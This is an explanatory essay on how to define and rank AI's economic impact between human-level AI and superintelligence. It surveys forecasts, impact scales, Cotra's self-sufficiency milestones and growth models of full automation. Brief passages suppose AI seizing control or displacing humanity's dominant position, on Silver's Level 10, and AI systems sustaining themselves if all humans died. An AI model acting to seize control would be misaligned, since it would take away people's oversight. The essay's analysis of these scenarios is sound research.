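# Intermediate levels of AI impact between human-level AI and superintelligence

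## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the range between them

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all of that work. A wide range of possible change lies between today's world and one remade by superintelligence. In that range, machines do most or all human work and output doubles in years or even months, but goods still come from mines, power stations and factories that today's engineers would recognise.

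Public argument about AI tends to skip this range. Readers have contrasted two forecasts since they appeared in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compared AI to electricity, and in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The two groups later described their differences together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The first group thought that superintelligence, nanofactories (machines that would assemble goods molecule by molecule) and Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around the Sun) might all arrive within ten years, while the second expected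 gradual, year-on-year improvement like that from earlier inventions.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still framed the debate as whether AI is normal. Economists and AI developers divide along a similar line. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a study by Damon Binder, most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, while people closer to the technology imagine something much more radical. A world whose output doubled every two years would fit neither picture, because it would be far stranger than electrification but would not have a Dyson swarm.

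### What counts as human-level, and what counts as super

Forecasters who give dates for AGI may mean different levels of capability by the term. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His next level is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. This need not be the same AI in every field, so one system might surpass Einstein at physics and another Mozart at music. Above that is what he calls Bostromian superintelligence, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines this level by what the AI could do with independent control of labs and factories, which is to advance technology by a century's worth of progress in a single year.

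In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a lower bar for AGI, which performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI, however, must outperform large organisations of experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field, spending ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the human team to 2010 technology because a team that could use anything it invented could in theory build an ASI first and give it the problem.

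There is a lot of room between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues note that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, and would fall between their AGI and their ASI. They see no need for finer levels because they treat intelligence as a continuum. They model it on a theoretical score, devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The exact position of a threshold on such a scale matters little as long as AGI and ASI are far apart. Real systems will also improve unevenly across tasks. Today's models are already superhuman at many things, so the first AGI will be too.

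The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines a milestone between human-level AI and superintelligence (ASI). Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this milestone Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. ASI comes later, and is defined as being twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on a test of ability and the best person scored 160, an ASI would have to score 280. Most professions have no common scale of that sort, so the ratio gives a rough sense of distance but would be hard to use as a test. The group's more recent *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes TED-AI more plainly as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

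None of these thresholds includes price. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) requires AGI to be able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. An AI that matched a good lawyer but cost a thousand times as much could pass Alexander's test but would fail Binder's. Binder's definition is more useful for questions about economic change, because nobody would hire an AI at that price.

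All of the definitions concern cognitive work. Full automation requires machines that can do every task in production, physical as well as cognitive. Binder argues that full automation follows fairly directly from AGI, because the whole range of remote jobs already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and an AI that had mastered those could operate a robot. If he is right, the gap between AGI and full automation is mostly the time it takes to manufacture the machines. But his argument concerns systems nobody has built yet, so anyone who treats a forecast of AGI as a forecast of full automation should state that assumption.

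### Capability, diffusion and impact

Capability is what AI can do. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to general use, and impact is how much the world changes as a result. Forecasters often conflate the three, treating a predicted date for superintelligence as the date for a transformed economy too.

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued most strongly for this distinction. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe "a long causal chain" between a gain in capability and an effect on society. Developers first produce a model, then turn it into products. Users have to learn new habits, and organisations and laws have to adapt, which often requires many parties to act together. Each stage can only happen so fast, and some are very slow. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone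 involved can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

Alexander, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar separation. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does even half of them, and he thinks it will probably last longer than the progression from human-level to superhuman AI. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether greater capability shortens the gap. They argue that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so improving a system's design can't remove them. Alexander replies that companies adopt computers slowly because they need an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and that an AGI could supply all of this itself and train the staff too. Both can be right about different obstacles, since a capable AI could make up for a shortage of skilled help but could not remove a legal requirement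 for a human signature, or at least not in the same way. Alexander thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a long gap.

Capability and impact are also measured with different data, which diverged in mid-2026. AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, as Binder noted that August. Yet the July update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators, showed no decisive evidence of an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. The electricity comparison would lead one to expect this result, but so would the early years of a much faster change, so the indicators cannot yet be used to distinguish the two.

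AI's impact can grow even if its capabilities do not improve. Genewein and colleagues describe a fixed AI workload whose computing cost falls fourfold every year, a rate they consider conservative. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a handful of organisations can afford now. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialisation. They add that costs might fall more slowly in practice, for instance if much of the new computing power went into AI research.

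Conversely, very high capability does not guarantee any particular level of impact. A superintelligence confined to a laboratory would change little until someone acted on its output. Genewein and colleagues also caution that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing, build a Dyson sphere or restore the climate. The intelligence of AI systems and the speed at which the world changes are therefore separate questions.

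### Growth rates and doubling times

Economic growth rates are easiest to compare as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it multiplies by (1 + *g*)^*t* over *t* years and doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, and in about 2.6 years at 30%.

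Some studies instead give a continuous rate, in which growth compounds at every instant rather than once a year. The doubling time is then 0.693 divided by the rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a continuous rate of 0.59 a year as one estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. At that rate, the economy would double in about 1.2 years. It would grow by about 80% a year, rather than 59%, because the growth compounds within the year.

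| Growth in one year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 14 times as large |
| 80% | 0.59 | 1.2 years | about 365 times as large |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | 1,024 times as large |

Small differences in doubling time thus lead to very large differences in scale. Output grows eightfold in three doublings, which take about 70 years at 3% annual growth, eight years at 30%, and three and a half years at a continuous growth rate of 0.59 per year.

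Binder measures doubling in physical output, such as steel, machinery and energy, and does not try to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP). His reason is that machines that made everything, including more machines, would drive down the prices of goods, and GDP depends on those prices. A factory sector that doubled every year could therefore show up as much slower GDP growth.

### A working definition

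Intermediate impact can be defined as change about ten or more times faster than in today's rich economies, but not fast enough to bring technology near physical limits within a few years. This definition leaves open how capable the AI must be. Binder's central case fits it. He assumes full automation but no other new technology and no superintelligence, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades today.

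The range between human-level AI and superintelligence has no agreed name. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* applies its title to the period when AI is just beginning to outstrip people at open-ended tasks, and observes that discussion tends to focus on the endgame. *Four Phases of AGI* puts "moderately-superhuman AGI" between human-level and superintelligent AGI. Both labels describe the capability of AI systems, so neither would apply to a world in which AI had stopped at expert level but industry was doubling every year.

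The edges of the range are also a choice. Rich economies have lately grown by around 2% a year, so a tenfold speed-up means growth of about 20% a year, which doubles output in just under four years. Economists who write about "explosive growth" usually mean at least 30% a year for the whole world, about ten times the recent global rate. Nothing special happens at either threshold, but both exclude the kind of growth economists already know. China's output grew by around 10% a year for long stretches after 1980, which changed the country profoundly but is still below both thresholds.

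The upper edge is harder to set, because a growth rate alone cannot define it. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that better use of known methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. At four months, output would grow about 500-fold in three years, but the economy would still consist of power plants, machine tools and construction sites, and would require no new science. Alexander's century of technology in a single year is much nearer the upper edge, since several such years in a row might well reach the limits of physics. The definition of the upper edge therefore has to refer to the kind of technology in use. The definition also needs the words "within a few years", since almost any economy that kept doubling annually would eventually reach physical limits.

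## Ways to define and rank impact within that range

The working definition of intermediate impact is based mainly on speed, but most existing terms describe the size of a change. The best known of these is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this definition with three others and found all four ambiguous.

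### Transformative AI and its grades

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI sets no time limit. The Industrial Revolution in Britain lasted from about the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, so a change of the same size due to AI could take a hundred years and still qualify. The definition also sets no upper limit on impact, since AI that built a Dyson swarm by 2040 would be "more significant" too. It therefore covers almost everything in the intermediate range, along with slower changes and far more extreme ones.

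Other writers have defined "transformative AI" differently. In 2018, Allan Dafoe used it for AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. That same year, Michael Horowitz defined it by capability, as AI that can do more than a narrow task but is not yet superintelligent. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used it for AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and noted that specialists had not agreed on a threshold. Their own survey was about capability instead. At three AI conferences in 2018, they asked people when AI systems could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecast from 164 complete responses was a 50% chance that AI could do half of these tasks within ten years.

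Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to reduce the confusion by dividing transformative change from AI into three levels. A change counts as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in breadth (how many areas of life a change affects) and extremity (how large the change is for its time). Narrowly transformative AI permanently alters one field, as nuclear weapons altered war. Transformative AI alters most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and one sign would be a general rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI would shift long-run measures of human progress, such as world output, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They think many narrower systems together could cause even radical transformation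 without any of them reaching human level.

The radical grade includes the intermediate range and everything more extreme, so the grades don't help define the range's upper edge. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each grade by what an AI technology could lead to, because nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. A system sitting unused in a laboratory could therefore hold the top grade. The grades suit a government deciding what to prepare for, but an economist would need another measure to tell whether the change had begun.

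### The Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver proposed a finer ranking, the Technological Richter Scale, in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It runs from 1 to 10. As on the earthquake scale, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and inventions at each level are about ten times as rare. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Silver's description of each level.

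| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea that goes no further | A half-formed thought in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone uses but never spreads | A family's better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | Any first sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | The leading brand of windscreen wipers |
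| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (low), the video recorder (high) |
| 7 | A leading technology of the decade | Credit cards (low), social media (high) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking humanity's dominant position |

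The tenfold steps are less exact than they sound because the scale has no unit. An earthquake's energy can be measured, but nobody can measure how much impact a credit card has had. Silver puts nuclear weapons at Level 9 partly because, in expected-value terms, they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, whereas he puts electricity at Level 8 for effects it has already had. Mowshowitz also objects that Silver rates the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, a whole level above the microwave oven. In a poll he ran, his readers favored the microwave by a wide margin.

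An economy that doubled every year would go well beyond electrification, so it would be at least a 9. Silver defines a 10 by a change in who dominates the planet, so reaching that level would not depend on growth. If people stayed firmly in charge of the machines, a 9 might be right. AI that seized control would be a 10 even if it then let industry stagnate. The intermediate range therefore covers part of each of the top two levels.

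Mowshowitz doubts that AI could stop at Level 9. He thinks AI capable enough to reach that level would probably be superintelligent or able to help build a superintelligence, and Level 10 would soon follow. He writes that when he tries to picture a lasting 9, his brain answers "does not compute". This suggests that AI would pass through the range quickly, not that it would skip it.

### Where a panel of experts puts AI in 2040

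The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked a large panel to forecast AI's impact on Silver's scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in the summer of 2025. Across the panel's first three surveys, 339 experts took part at least once: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the American public. Each person estimated the probability that AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040 would match each level from 5 to 10.

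On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least Level 8 and a 32% chance that it would reach Level 9 or 10. The public gave 43% and 22%, respectively. The experts gave a 16% chance to Level 6 or below. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those invited. When the institute gave their answers less weight to correct for this, the overall results barely changed.

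The second round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts now gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, while superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Not everyone answered both rounds. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who did, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of this group stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

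On a logarithmic scale, an average level hides how much the highest levels contribute to expected impact. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, the 11% chance that experts give Level 10 accounts for about four-fifths of the total impact they expect, while the 35% chance they give Level 8 accounts for less than 3%. Two experts could both say that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still expect very different total impacts if one gives Level 10 a 2% chance and the other gives it 20%.

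The survey also included a question about AGI, defined as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, yet the experts gave a 35% chance to Level 9 or 10 by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians and averages, but the gap suggests that many experts think AI could matter as much as the printing press without being AGI in this sense.

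### How far production still depends on people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures impact by how much output would be lost if people disappeared. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she observes that the loss has always been 100% in every major sector. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but without farmers the tractors would sit idle and everyone would starve. She defines three thresholds for when this stops being true.

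- **Adequacy** comes when machines can first produce some output in a sector with no people at all, however slowly.
- **Parity** comes when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the people would. People may still be better at many of the tasks.
- **Supremacy** comes when removing the people would raise output, because they only get in the way. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner has nothing to add to the best programs.

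The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Cotra guesses that farming with medieval tools would cut yields by well over 90%, while farming without people would cut them by 100%, leaving nothing. Adequacy would therefore be a major break with the past even if the machines produced very little.

Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI research is the work of making AI systems better. AI production covers everything needed to make and run them, from chip factories and the equipment inside them to power plants. She thinks adequacy in research is very close or may even have been reached, and expects the other milestones to follow within years. People may not notice when adequacy is reached, because testing for it would mean handing a company's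 work to AI systems that could barely manage alone, and a company with good human researchers would have no reason to do that.

The thresholds do not correspond to particular rates of economic growth. AI could reach supremacy in research while factories went on much as before. It could also reach adequacy in production while the economy grew very slowly, since machines that took fifty years to double their own numbers without help would still qualify. Conversely, an economy could grow fast and still fail the test for adequacy. If people did only one task in a hundred but nothing could run without that task, removing them would stop everything.

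In another essay, Cotra combines capability and deployment in a single milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, mines and power stations, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Capability alone would not be enough, because if people still ran the power plants when they died, the AI systems might lack the robots to take over. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects AI and chip companies to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also doesn't require the systems to become more intelligent, to keep the threshold as low as possible.

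The journalist Timothy B. Lee challenged Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and they found that they disagreed most about the physical work. Cotra thought self-sufficiency more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance within twenty at less than 10%. He doubted that robots would soon match human hands or run for years without repair, and he pointed out that much of the knowledge in a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra replied that companies would have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware.

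They also discussed a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical jobs. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough if there were millions of robots. Lee thought it would probably take tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world and someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there gets stuck. The number of people an AI population needs is a more useful measure than a yes-or-no milestone. That number could fall from billions to thousands over many years, and most of the intermediate range might lie within that period.

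### Slightly smarter, or much cheaper

Second Thoughts defines intermediate superintelligence by ability. Its author, Steve Newman, explains how a modest lead over people at almost all economically meaningful tasks could have large effects. A weak programmer might plan a project with twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long on each, so it takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, and advantages multiply across them. A twofold advantage at each of five layers would make a project 32 times as fast.

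However, talent does not always limit how fast work gets done. A crane operator cannot lift faster than the crane, and a brilliant AI researcher still has to wait for a model to train. Newman could not tell whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development. If the rest of the economy sped up by similar factors, a threefold speedup would fall well short of the intermediate range and a thousandfold speedup would overshoot it.

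Cognitive industrialisation depends on price rather than ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, because hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the computing needed to about a third. Customers' prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year in the studies they cite. Genewein and colleagues expect these declines to make AI work a commodity, with buyers switching freely between suppliers.

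They caution that many cognitive tasks might still need people, and that those tasks would then slow down the rest. Cheap AI thinking could change offices and laboratories a great deal while the economy kept growing at an ordinary rate. The term also fits badly where AI systems compete against one another. In cybersecurity, an attacker with last year's model at a thousandth of the price may still lose to a defender with this year's.

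### Two hard cases

A real case and an imaginary one show how differently these concepts rank the same world. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen in 2000. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel had given AI only a 20% chance of solving one of them, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030, according to Murphy and colleagues.

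In the same month, American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs out of roughly 160 million, and unemployment was 4.0%, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The labour market hardly moved, even though AI could already help settle the most famous problem in mathematics. The official count covers the pay period that includes the 12th, before the proof came out, and a theorem shouldn't be expected to affect hiring anyway.

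Suppose AI systems and robots do every job in the economy as well as a skilled worker does now. They build more mines, factories and power stations of existing kinds, but never invent anything. In Binder's central case, which is much like this, physical output doubles about once a year.

| Concept | What it measures | Riemann proof, November 2026 | Automated economy without invention |
|---|---|---|---|
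| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Size of the change in society | Not yet | Yes |
| Grades of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Permanence, breadth and extremity | Narrow, at most | Radical |
| Technological Richter Scale | Overall importance, by judgement | Low for the proof, unsettled for AI | 9 or 10 |
| Cotra's research milestones | Dependence on human researchers | Unclear | Below adequacy |
| Cotra's production milestones | Dependence on human workers | Below adequacy | Parity or beyond |
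| Intermediate superintelligence | Ability compared with people | In one field only | No |
| Cognitive industrialisation | Price and spread of existing skills | Under way | Complete |
| Doubling time | Speed of economic change | Decades | About a year |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. The proof does not show that AI is adequate at mathematical research in Cotra's sense, because Claude had a human partner. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Cotra's test depends on whether Claude would have found the proof without that guidance, which their joint success does not show.

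The imaginary economy might also fail to be self-sufficient, although nobody works in it. Cotra requires the AI population to keep growing indefinitely, and she thinks this would eventually take new science, as the best ores and the easiest sources of power ran out. An economy that invented nothing could be highly productive and double many times before then, but it would fall short of her milestone in the long run.

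No single scale can rank both cases correctly for every purpose. The AI of November 2026 ranks higher on ability at the hardest intellectual work, since it helped to prove something mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, while the imaginary AI has never had a new idea. But the imaginary AI ranks higher on effect on how people live. The first ranking would badly mislead a ministry preparing for mass unemployment, and the second would be just as misleading for an agency worried about what AI might discover. Averaging the two measures would be worse, because both cases would get a middling score and look alike.

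Cotra's milestones work better here than the other concepts because they already separate research from production. They don't measure pace, though, so they need to be paired with a doubling time. Using both makes the two cases easy to distinguish. Only the imaginary economy is in the intermediate range. Its output doubles every year, although its minds are unremarkable, whereas November 2026 had superhuman results in one field but ordinary growth.

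## Economic growth when machines can do all human work

Ordinary growth theory predicts a large jump in growth once machines can do every job, because labour is the one major input that nobody can manufacture today. A firm can spend its profits on more lathes, lorries and computers, but a country cannot decide to double its workforce by next year. Economists often write the relationship like this:

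*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) and *L* is labour. The exponent *α* is roughly 0.3 in rich countries. If capital and labour both double, so does output. If capital alone doubles, output rises by only 23%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

### Growth with a fixed workforce

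A hypothetical economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 300. It invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. In the first year it invests 20 and loses 15, so its capital grows by 1.7% to 305, but its output grows by only 0.5%. As this continues, wear catches up with investment. Growth stops once capital reaches about 452 and output about 113, because all the investment then goes to replacing worn-out machines.

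Once economic growth stalls, only better technology can restart it. Rich countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution by making each worker about 2% more productive every year, as Trammell and Korinek explain in their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025).

### Growth when machines supply the labour

If machines can also do the workers' jobs, factories can make more labour. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the formula simplifies to *Y* = *aK*, where *K* now includes the machine workers and *a* is the yearly output per unit of capital. The growth rate is *a* times the share of output invested, minus the rate at which capital wears out.

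Suppose capital worth 100 produces 100 a year, with the same 20% investment and 5% wear. The economy invests 20, loses 5 to wear and grows by 15%. The next year it starts with 115, invests 23, loses 5.75 and grows by 15% again. It doubles every five years for as long as it can find materials and energy. If it invested 35% of its output, it would grow by 30% a year.

Cheap machines matter as much as high investment. If it took capital worth 300 to produce the same output of 100, investing 20% of output would give growth of only 1.7% a year. That growth would never fade, but it would not be explosive.

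Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that a machine worker might cost about $15,000 at the chip prices of the time. They assumed that AI could match a person with as much computation as the human brain uses, which they put at 10^15 operations a second. An economy that could buy workers at this price would grow by 30% a year if it invested about 20% of its output, as Western countries normally do.

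The result depends heavily on the price of each worker. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also plausible, each worker costs $150,000, and by the same formula the economy would have to invest all its output. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robot bodies out of the calculation, though they mention industrial welding robots at around $100,000 each. Including one per worker at that price would raise the required investment to about 83% of output. They expect costs to fall, since the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. At that rate of halving, a tenfold fall in computing costs would take a little over eight years.

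Land and minerals cannot be manufactured, so they still limit growth. But owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, which suggests the limit is weak. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model with a fixed resource, steady growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that cannot be built. If technology improves by 1% a year and labour and resources together receive two-thirds of income, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If only resources are fixed and they receive 5% of income, it grows by 20% a year, which is at the lower edge of the intermediate range.

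### More researchers and more ideas

Machines could also do research, which would make *A* grow faster. In the models that most of these economists use, the growth rate of technology is proportional to *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*, where *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and *β* is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The ratio *λ*/*β* matters most. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one-third, from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually supports technology that is 26% better.

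If AI did all the research but factories still needed people, that ratio would be one-third, too low to sustain growth by itself. Suppose output doubles and pays for twice as many AI researchers. They eventually raise technology, and with it output, by 26%. That pays for 26% more researchers, who add another 8%, and each later gain is smaller. Growth would be steady if the ratio were exactly 1, because each doubling of output would fund another, and it would accelerate if the ratio were higher. At one-third, lasting growth still needs a growing population, and automating research raises the long-run growth rate only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

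When production is automated as well, better technology raises *a*, the output from each unit of capital, and so raises the growth rate itself. Growth would be steady if technology stood still, but would accelerate if technology kept improving, even with research getting harder. A fixed resource would prevent this acceleration only if its share of income were larger than *λ*/*β*, and a share of 5% is far below a ratio of one-third. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in a slightly different way.

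Economists call this kind of acceleration hyperbolic. If the first doubling took eight years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 16 years. Resources would run short long before then, so the mathematics can describe a period of acceleration but not where it ends.

The estimate of one-third is based on research done by humans, and AI researchers may differ. A company could run many copies of its best AI scientist, whereas human research teams have had to recruit less able people as they expanded. Correcting for that raises the ratio to about three-fifths, according to work that Trammell and Korinek cite. The ratio may be around 5 for computer chips alone, and it appears to be above 1 for software. But some experiments have to be done one after another, and firms may invest less in inventions that rivals will soon make obsolete.

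Two more recent models add further conditions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that greater capability alone cannot keep AI research accelerating. AI systems must also become cheaper to run so that their number grows, because a fixed population of AI researchers cannot sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI learns to do more tasks from the data that economic activity generates. Accumulating only data or only capital produces limited growth, but accumulating both produces runaway growth.

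### Explosive growth and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu use the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth, but measure growth from world output's previous peak so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They give three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can replace human labour. Two are the mechanisms above, a fast-growing machine workforce and faster technological progress. The third is a one-off jump in output as AI takes over existing work. In one of their examples, AI automates 90% of tasks and output rises a hundredfold. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over the period, even if it stopped afterwards.

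They then assess nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Likely to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades, worldwide, against huge incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Land and energy leave room for about 100 times today's output | Unlikely |
| Automation takes too long | Even a slow transition would probably take 30–40 years, with the largest gains at the end | Unlikely |
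| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | A growing machine workforce could be enough without it | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Output could still rise about eightfold if this covered a quarter of tasks | Very unlikely |
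| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits stop growth | The limits are several orders of magnitude away | Very unlikely |

One of the weaker replies, on regulation, is that England tried and failed to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. But England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners while using it freely at home, so its failure is weak evidence about whether countries could restrict AI within their own borders, as many have done with nuclear power.

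Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They consider each objection unlikely to succeed, but the chance that at least one succeeds is much higher. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of success, there would be only a 44% chance that all of them failed. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be somewhat correlated, which makes it more likely that all of them fail. For example, if intelligence is very good at getting around one obstacle, it is probably good at getting around others.

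### How quickly the machine workforce grows

A long-run growth rate does not show how soon an economy would reach it. The research organisation Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to simulate the transition. One part of the model calculates how much computing power spending on chips and research produces, adjusted for improvements in software. Another part uses that computing power to estimate the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for them. The last part calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI. The model makes rapid expansion expensive because suppliers of chips and other equipment cannot scale up instantly.

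Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates an economy in which an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. In these simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, which is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data-centre project and about half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. The planner invests so much because full automation would capture much of that pay. Real investors are far less certain of the reward and would share it with competitors, so the figure is more useful as a measure of what full automation would be worth than as a forecast of spending. Epoch AI's model has optional settings that add uncertainty or reduce the benefit investors expect from research, and both lower investment.

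Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a calmer conclusion about the long run. He assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, output becomes linear in computing power:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

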